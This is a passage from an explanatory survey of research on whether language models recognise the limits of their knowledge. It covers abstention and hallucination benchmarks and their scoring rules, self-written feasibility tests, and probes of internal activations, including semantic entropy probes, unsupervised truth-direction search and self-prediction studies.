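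Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of known unknowns to nearly zero on medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 performed almost the same with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. This conflicts with the SelfAware result, though the smallest models in that earlier study could answer almost nothing.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the instruction-tuned models from which each was trained. Reasoning training raised accuracy but cut abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

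Open checkpoints of Tülu 3 suggest a cause. Abstention mostly improved as developers trained the model on example conversations and human preferences, then fell when they rewarded it for verifiably correct answers. That reward gives a model no incentive to abstain. The result may not hold for current models, because the evidence comes from models of 2024 and early 2025, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect on abstention.

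Failing to abstain also doesn't prove that a model missed the problem. Models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought, then ignored it in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but don't decline it. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision. AbstentionBench therefore partly measures willingness to decline. It also partly measures careful reading, since a missing weight is a gap in the question, not in the model's knowledge.

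### Facts that one model lacks

Finding out which facts a model lacks requires grading its answers. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, did this for the open model Llama-2-7b-chat. They drew ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and used a program to check whether each contained the right answer. Under their main rule, they labeled a question as known only if all ten answers were right. The model knew 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions by this rule. Another model would get different labels for the same questions.

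Cheng and colleagues used the resulting "I don't know" dataset to measure a model's *truthful rate*, the share of questions that it either answers correctly or declines when it doesn't know the answer. Before they trained the model, it scored 66.9% when prompted to reply "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer.

This dataset also shows how much the type of question matters. Under the same prompt, the model declined 92% of questions about invented entities, which no model could know, but only 54% of the TriviaQA questions classed as unknown to it. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the figure was 55%. The strict ten-out-of-ten rule explains some of the difference, because a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten still counts as unknown. Even so, the results suggest that recognising an invented entity is much easier than noticing a gap in knowledge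 about a real one.

The threshold also affects the truthful rate. Cheng and colleagues found that the rate rose as they required more of the ten answers to be right, and concluded that a strict rule helps a model tell what it knows. But a stricter rule also labels more questions as unknown, which raises the score of any model that often declines to answer.

Other factual tests score only one reply per question. SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, reports the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, and an F-score that combines this share with overall accuracy. The F-score is 2c/(n + m), where c is the number of right answers, n the number of questions and m the number attempted. It differs from SelfAware's F1.

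Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a harder test for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications. The model works without tools, and its prompt explains that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. With c right answers, p partly right, i wrong and a abstentions, the net score, which they call the Omniscience Index, is

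100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so answering is better than abstaining only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct.

### What a model scores if it always abstains

Suppose a model knows the answers to four questions out of ten. One version always abstains and another always answers. A third, selective version answers five questions, getting three right and two wrong, and abstains on four that it doesn't know and one that it does. The table gives their scores, including the "awareness" score from *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024). Awareness is the average of the share of known questions that the model answers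 correctly and the share of unknown questions that it declines.

| Rule | Always abstains | Always answers | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Recall, as in AbstentionBench | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| F1, as in SelfAware | 75% | 0% | 73% |
| Truthful rate | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Awareness score | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Omniscience Index | 0 | −20 | +10 |
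| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0% | 100% | 29% |

The model that always abstains beats the selective one on recall, F1 and hallucination rate, even though it has shown no self-knowledge. AbstentionBench guards against this by also measuring precision, which was generally high. The model that always answers ranks first on accuracy, the only metric in many benchmarks. The awareness score is the easiest to interpret here, since always answering and always abstaining both score 50%.

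Many published results look different when compared with always abstaining. On the full SelfAware dataset, always abstaining gives an F1 of 47%. *KnowRL* instead drew 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, which raises this baseline to 66.7%. Both of its models scored below that before training (56.1% and 62.2%). On Known-Unknown Questions, the baseline is 67%, while the Llama 2 base models scored between 51% and 56%. Always abstaining can also score well on the truthful rate. Llama-2-7b-chat lacked the answers to 75.35% of Natural Questions, so declining every question would have scored higher than the best version Cheng and colleagues trained, which reached 72.3%.

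When Jackson and colleagues published AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth out of 36. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

### Scores in late 2026

The best net score has since risen from 4.8 to 54. In the October 2026 revision of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the old and new scores are not strictly comparable. On an earlier leaderboard that used the original questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

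The next table gives the share of right and wrong answers for five models. Each row starts from two published figures, and the rest are calculated from them using the formulas above, so the last digit may be off. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
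| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gets about 9 more questions right out of every 100 and about 17 more wrong. When it can't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two thirds of the time, much like the leading models of 2025, so most of its progress on this test comes from knowing more. Gemini 4 Carbon knows a lot but often abstains, and only about one in fourteen of the answers it does give is wrong.

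The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. The lowest on the earlier board was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B. A model with about a billion parameters cannot hold many of these facts, so it must have declined nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new board, 4%, but it is not in the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. A perfectly calibrated model with 0.8 confidence in every answer should answer every question under the Index, which would give it a net score of 60 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

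The net score avoids these extremes but still combines a model's discrimination with its willingness to guess. The prompt ranks declining above a wrong answer but doesn't specify how much better it is. A model that answers whenever its chance of being right is above 30% could separate its likely successes from its likely failures well and still score lower than a more cautious model. Like model C in the first section's example, it would only need a different cut-off. Measuring discrimination separately from willingness to guess requires a confidence for every question, or several runs with different stated penalties.

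The selection of questions creates another bias. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. Suppose a calibrated model has 0.8 confidence in each of 100 answers, and 80 are right. If the filter removes half of the questions the model got right and none that it got wrong, 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones remain. Accuracy drops to 67%, so the same model now looks overconfident. The bias should be strongest for models used in the filtering and for closely related models.

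Leaked questions are a smaller concern. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private parts of the new version differ by only 0.2 points on average.

Among open models in the 2025 results, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than some larger models. This is mildly encouraging for label-free training, since most of that work uses models with about 9 billion parameters.

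### Tests that a model writes for itself

All the factual tests above need an answer key. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, tried to do without one by letting each model set its own limits and then checking whether it kept to them. The test has three steps:

1. The model writes 450 tasks that it considers feasible for itself and 450 that it considers infeasible. The prompt urges it to get close to its limits. For each infeasible task it has one of 11 reasons, such as missing context, a malicious aim or too much computation.
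2. The researchers remove malformed tasks and pick 400 of each sort at random.
3. The model receives these tasks again and either attempts each one, which counts as judging it feasible, or declines and gives a reason from the same list.

Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the two judgements agree. For a task that the model wrote as infeasible, the judgements agree only if the model later declines it for the same reason.

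Suppose a model writes ten feasible and ten infeasible tasks. It later attempts six of the feasible ones and declines four. Of the infeasible ones, it attempts three, declines two for the original reason and declines five for other reasons. Its feasible-or-infeasible verdicts agree on 6 + 7 = 13 of the 20 tasks, or 65%. But the test counts a correct refusal only if the reason also matches, which leaves 6 + 2 = 8 agreements, an accuracy of 40%.

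This is one way a seemingly binary judgement can score below 50%. Choosing both the verdict and the reason at random would score about 27%, because it would match half of the feasible tasks but only 1 in 22 of the infeasible ones. *KnowRL* also uses this test, and its starting models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 33.6% and 39.2%. If it counts mismatched reasons in the same way, both did somewhat better than chance.

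A model can also score below 50% by systematically reversing its verdicts, and it would score zero if it reversed all of them. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large wrote tasks about the limits of their abilities, they reversed their verdicts only by declining some tasks that they had written as feasible.

Kale and Nadadur tested five models, which had overall accuracies between 71% and 78%. The best result with any one prompt was 80%, and they conclude that models misjudge their own abilities at least 20% of the time. The numbers don't support this, because some of the disagreements are only about overlapping reasons. For three of the five models, the most common mix-up was between "incoherent context" and "illogical or ill-formed", both of which could easily describe the same task.

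A high score would not show self-knowledge either, because nobody checks whether the answers are correct. A model receives full credit if it writes a long multiplication as a feasible task, attempts it and gets it wrong. It also receives full credit if it writes only trivial tasks, such as simple sums, and obviously impossible ones, such as lifting a piano.

In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), Kale and Nadadur made the test harder to pass by rote. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote 136 science, technology, engineering and medicine problems that it claimed it could solve. An automatic process then made three variants of each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into another language and changing the numbers by about 15%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined 79% of the variants, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 46%.

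The researchers argue that the models had memorised familiar problems and mistook this for skill. Alternatively, the changes may have spoiled some of the problems. Altering every number in a medical case or a chemistry problem can make it inconsistent, and the researchers checked only 10% of the variants by hand. Nobody tested whether the models could solve the originals. Declining a variant may therefore have been the better judgement.

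The same paper's second measure is the share of pairs that disagree among the four versions of a problem. If a model answers the original but declines all three variants, three of the six pairs disagree, for a score of 0.5. If it declines only two variants, four pairs disagree, for a score of 0.67. A model that reverses its original decision on more variants can therefore appear more stable.

A model can also help itself pass a test by including the answer in what it writes. *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) describes tests in which a model writes something to a specification and later has to verify it. One paragraph included the claim that it "consists of precisely 58 words", so the model could read the number there instead of counting. Prompting the model to act as an expert raised its self-knowledge score without making its writing or its checking more accurate. The paper also describes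 tests in which the material was altered so that the correct verdict changed, for example by moving a date back a day. No model did well at both keeping its verdict when it should and changing it when it should.

A test with an answer key can distinguish a model that rightly keeps its answers from one that fails to correct its errors. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ask four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and follow each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They count corrections of wrong answers separately from unjustified changes to right ones. Some of the models abandoned right answers when challenged. A model that never changed its answers would avoid this, but it would also keep all its errors.

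In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a model answers a question and then, in a separate turn, replies yes or no to whether it could have answered correctly. The separate turn is meant to limit the first answer's influence on the second. But Ackerman (2026) warns that convincing self-reports can come from a model's memory of how people in its training text talk about their own uncertainty. His tests instead adapt experiments on animals, which cannot describe their doubts but can decline a trial when they are uncertain. To score such a test, researchers still need an answer key and a second run in which the model has to answer, so that they can tell whether it would have failed the trials it declined.

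## Do a model's internal states register what it does not know?

A model's statements about its own uncertainty may only imitate how people write about theirs, so its activations are also worth examining. These are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text in a fixed sequence of steps called layers, with several thousand for every token after each layer. If the activations differ systematically between questions the model will get right and questions it will get wrong, the model contains information about its limits, and training might teach it to use that information.

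### How a linear probe works

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a difference in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is about the simplest one possible:

1. Give the model a trivia question and save its activations at the question's last token, before it writes any of the answer.
2. Let the model answer at temperature 0 and mark the answer against an answer key.
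3. Average the saved activations over the questions it got right (μ_right) and over those it got wrong (μ_wrong). The difference, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, is a direction in the space of activations.
4. Score a new question by how far its activations h lie along that direction: (h − μ) · w / |w|, where μ is the midpoint of the two averages.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference between these averages, w, is (2, 0), and their midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.8, 4) falls 0.8 from the midpoint along w, on the side of the right answers. The second activation doesn't affect the result because its average is the same for both groups.

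The researchers used 10,000 separate trivia questions to choose the best layer for each model, which was usually between the middle and the end. They then trained the probe on other trivia questions and measured its AUROC on new trivia and on five other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence and trained a classifier on only the text of the question, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

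| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
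| Grade-school word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so much of what a probe finds there may be the question's difficulty, which can be judged from its wording. The probe clearly beat the classifier when the subject changed to people, cities or sums, which suggests that it had also found something about the model. No method worked on word problems, where success depends on a calculation the model has not yet done. Researchers dispute whether an outside observer could find the same information about the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's own activations have a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics.

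Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them to answer. The probe scored the questions that got this reply even lower than the ones the models answered incorrectly.

An ordinary probe uses the model's own activations, but it also needs the marks in step 2, which come from outside the model. It needs few of them. A probe trained on 160 marked answers was fairly good, and one trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full set of 48,540. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that a probe can find only concepts for which somebody has prepared labelled examples.

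Training probes on labeled answers also makes it harder to claim that a model "knew" an answer it failed to give. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained to pick the right option from the models' activations were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. The activations therefore contained information that the models did not fully use in their output. But each probe was trained on labeled examples from the same benchmark, an advantage the model did not have.

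### Directions for known and unknown names

Recognising a name may be part of the signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

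They searched the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, because it only has to reproduce the activations. The researchers then used labels to look for directions that were active on known entities and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four entity types. They found both kinds, mostly in the middle layers. One direction was active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for an invented player called Wilson Brown, for *20 Angry Men* and for "Turquoise Submarine".

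A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether a model uses it, Ferrando and colleagues applied *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but lowered its overall refusal rate only slightly. Erasing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

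The steering results also suggest how the direction works. Certain parts of the model normally retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention.

These directions came from base models, yet they control refusals in chat models. Most likely, pretraining creates the signal and later training connects it to the words "I don't know". The connection was far from complete. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

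Recognising a name also does not reliably show that a model knows a particular fact about the person. A model can know a lot about LeBron James but not his shoe size. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a second search, on questions that the models had answered, for directions that separate right answers from wrong ones. The best single direction in the older Gemma 2B chat model separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this direction is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

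### A probe without an answer key

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used disagreement among a model's answers in place of an answer key. For each question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1, and a separate language model grouped the answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They measured the spread of meanings with *semantic entropy*, which is −Σ p ln p over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ.

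They then divided the questions into high and low spread and trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from the activations of a single answer. The method is label-free, but it uses an outside model to compare meanings.

The experiments used Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted high spread with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did only slightly worse using activations from before the answer began. Some of the highest scores are less impressive because one dataset, of biomedical questions, contains many yes-or-no questions. These rarely produce much spread, so a probe could do well by recognising the format.

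A further test makes it unlikely that format explains the whole result. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B the same trivia questions along with a passage containing the answer, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

Predicting spread is useful only if spread indicates errors. On the kinds of question used in training, probes that predict spread detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained to predict correctness. Their average AUROC differed by less than three points in either direction. On new kinds of question, the spread probes did better in all six comparisons, by 2 to 11 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that spread is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A probe trained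 on correctness may learn which topics in its training set are hard. Drawing ten samples and measuring the spread directly worked better than either probe, but took about ten times as much computation.

Semantic entropy has the same blind spot as agreement, since it is zero for a self-consistent error.

### The search for a truth direction

A signal for truth itself would avoid that problem, if anyone could find it without an answer key. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do so with logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and likewise for "No", so that the word itself no longer separates the two groups.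 A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could also make this term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, which the second term penalises. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25; 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05; and 1 and 0 give zero.

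Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Probes trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, excluding one that had trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment for bias towards one option, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

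But the loss does not distinguish truth from falsehood, because it stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped on every question, which is the same problem as with the two answer keys. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also outline a way to choose without labels, based on statements joined by "and".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the difficulty goes much deeper than a choice between two readings. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, for instance whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is

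[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

So a probe that counts letters can score as well as a perfect detector of truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could represent such a property, or that training would find it. The property a probe learns depends on what stands out in the activations.

Experiments show that a search for a truth direction can easily find the wrong property. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then searched without labels for a truth direction in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance (50%), and many of them perfectly separated reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the researchers added to the prompt that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative,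 and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Probes trained with labels remained accurate throughout.

The Alice case is more worrying because training on human writing can reward a model for representing what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that adding more logical rules to the loss would not solve the problem.

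Later work has mostly confirmed this diagnosis. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an early attempt to fix the method, notes that it removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements and assumes that the next most prominent one is truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each half of the loss alone. On statements about cities, the term based on negation gave 70% accuracy, the term that rewards confidence gave 98%, and the two together gave 99%, so the logical constraint added little. The confidence term pushes a probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, and truth is often among them because the paired statements differ in little else. The method failed, with 54% accuracy, on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the pairs did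 not isolate a single difference. Schouten and Bloem give a version with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the probe's random starting point, but its accuracy is about the same.

The direction can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), contrast-consistent search usually beat chance when the model had no earlier conversation in its context. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions related to that conversation and was unreliable even on general factual questions.

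*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results with a different label-free method, which matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general assistant. However, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets are too easy for such methods, because truth is their most prominent feature, their true and false examples are evenly balanced, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, and no method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining methods helped only partly. A model that trains on its own questions would face all three difficulties, since nobody balances its right and wrong answers and some of its questions will have no answer.

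### Recall and truth

If the label-free searches fail, the signal they look for may be missing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, true or false.

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association leads a model to answer correctly when asked where he studied (the example treats Chicago as the correct answer) but incorrectly when asked where he was born. In both cases the model uses something it learned about Obama. If it claims that an obscure person called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, however, it isn't using anything it learned about her.

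To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's access to the name in the prompt and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed the error as *associated* if the predictions changed more than the average for right answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

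They then trained probes on LLaMA's activations to tell right answers from each kind of error. The table includes the model's token probability for comparison.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

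This helps reconcile the study with the more hopeful results. Unassociated errors made up 84% of LLaMA's mistakes, so a probe tested on all errors together looks good even if it misses most of the associated ones. Adding associated errors to the training examples also lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Almost every error about the people and things with the fewest Wikipedia readers was unassociated, but about three in ten errors about those with the most readers were associated. Internal signals are therefore weakest on the subjects that people probably ask about most.

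The contrast comes partly from how the errors were sorted. The researchers classed errors as associated when the model relied on the name as heavily as it does when it is right, so these errors had to resemble right answers in at least that respect. They also found the same resemblance in other parts of the computation. Still, the best probe reached 0.69, so the activations contain some information about truth, but too little to rely on.

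### Surprise without expressions of doubt

A signal can also be strong without affecting what a model writes. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese. It had no later training to make it helpful or honest, so any expression of doubt had to come from the texts.

They measured its *perplexity*, which is exp(−average ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token of a text. A perplexity of 31 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 31 tokens each time. Perplexity is computed from the model's output probabilities, not its hidden activations, but a reader of the model's text never sees it.

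The average perplexity was 31.3 for 92 prompts about real historical events and 74.7, or 2.39 times as high, for 92 prompts about invented events, such as a Tang dynasty campaign against the Arab Empire. The average was highest, at 132.8, for prompts that added an invented detail to a real event, such as one in which the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying.

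The model expressed doubt more often when questions were familiar. Phrases such as "not known" or "unheard of" appeared in 8.3% of its replies to familiar questions and 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. Officials in the classical texts often open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer at length, and the model had apparently learned to use such phrases on the subjects where officials used them as a courtesy. The difference is uncertain because it rests on seven snapshots of one training run. Of eight small models in Chinese, English and Japanese, all but the two smallest Japanese ones had higher perplexity on invented history, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. For example, GPT-2 XL, with 1.56 billion parameters, put the population of Mars at 6.6 billion.

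Perplexity is a rough measure of ignorance because it rises with any unusual wording. The researchers wrote the invented prompts themselves, so the wording may have raised perplexity on those prompts. The model's average perplexity on a broader set of ordinary classical prompts was 229, far higher than on the invented history, so no single cut-off would separate what it knew from what it didn't. The models are also very small by current standards. Chen and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" at the right time requires explicit training. This fits the Gemma results, where chat training seems to have linked refusals to a signal that the base model already had.

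### What self-training could bring out

Self-training can make that connection only if the model's own output supplies a target that tracks the signal. The spread of the model's answers can serve as a target for missing knowledge, but there is no comparable target for truth, as the banana and shed examples show. The signal also has to take a similar form across subjects, or the model will learn to decline particular questions without learning what they have in common. In LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated errors produce similar activations across subjects, while the activations for associated errors vary about as much as those for correct answers.

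Cheang and colleagues tested how this affects training, using labels from outside the model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 unassociated errors, with each error replaced by a refusal. The model then declined 82% of the new questions that had produced unassociated errors before training, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for that type only to 33%.

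A label-free version could use the spread of the model's probabilities to choose which questions to decline, because LLaMA's probabilities were much more widely spread on unassociated errors than on right answers. But they were as concentrated on associated errors as on right answers. Even if spread picked out every unassociated error and nothing else, training would teach the model to keep giving the 1,406 associated errors along with the 3,506 right answers, so 29% of the answers it kept would be wrong.

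## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outside observer?

Suppose Llama can predict which questions it will get wrong, but Gemma, a different model, predicts Llama's errors equally well. Llama's apparent self-knowledge may then be only knowledge of which questions are hard. *Privileged access* is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of the same questions and answers lacks. The text-only classifier that beat most probes on trivia questions is one reason to doubt that models have much privileged access.

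If a model has privileged access to its own errors, training on self-generated data might teach it to report something that only it can detect. If it doesn't, training can still teach it which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, but any other model could learn the same thing from the same data.

### Predicting behaviour

The usual test compares *self-prediction* with *cross-prediction*, in which one model predicts another. An early positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, who asked models hypothetical questions about their own output. For instance, if someone asked the model to complete "Near the summits of Mount", what would be the second character of its response? A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The experiment had three steps:

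1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, so that it learns to answer such questions.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number of examples of the fine-tuned Llama's behaviour.
3. Test how well each model predicts Llama on kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples.

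Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no hypothetical questions. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suggest that a model does this by *self-simulation*, working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the output was long, such as when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or challenges would sway its answers (74.5%, against 76.5% for GPT-4o), and the training did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that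 a self-prediction advantage may reflect inherent differences between two models, such as different training data, rather than introspection.

The most important limit here is that the models predicted their own behaviour rather than whether their answers were correct. A model that can foresee its answer can work out the answer's second character, but not whether the answer is right. Self-simulation could therefore reveal that a model's answers would vary if the question were repeated, but not that the model would keep giving the same wrong answer.

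Later tests on behaviour have produced conflicting results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case. A model's own explanation removed 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, compared with 28% to 33% for an explanation by a different model that had made the same decision. The advantage was small, but it appeared in all five model families tested, including Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a response. For each model's responses, the other model's predictions were as accurate as its own.

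### Predicting correctness

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the same kind of comparison on correctness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 graded answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Each model learned to predict whether its own answers and the other's were correct, in one version from the question alone and in another from the question and answer. The table gives the AUROC on about 3,500 new questions.

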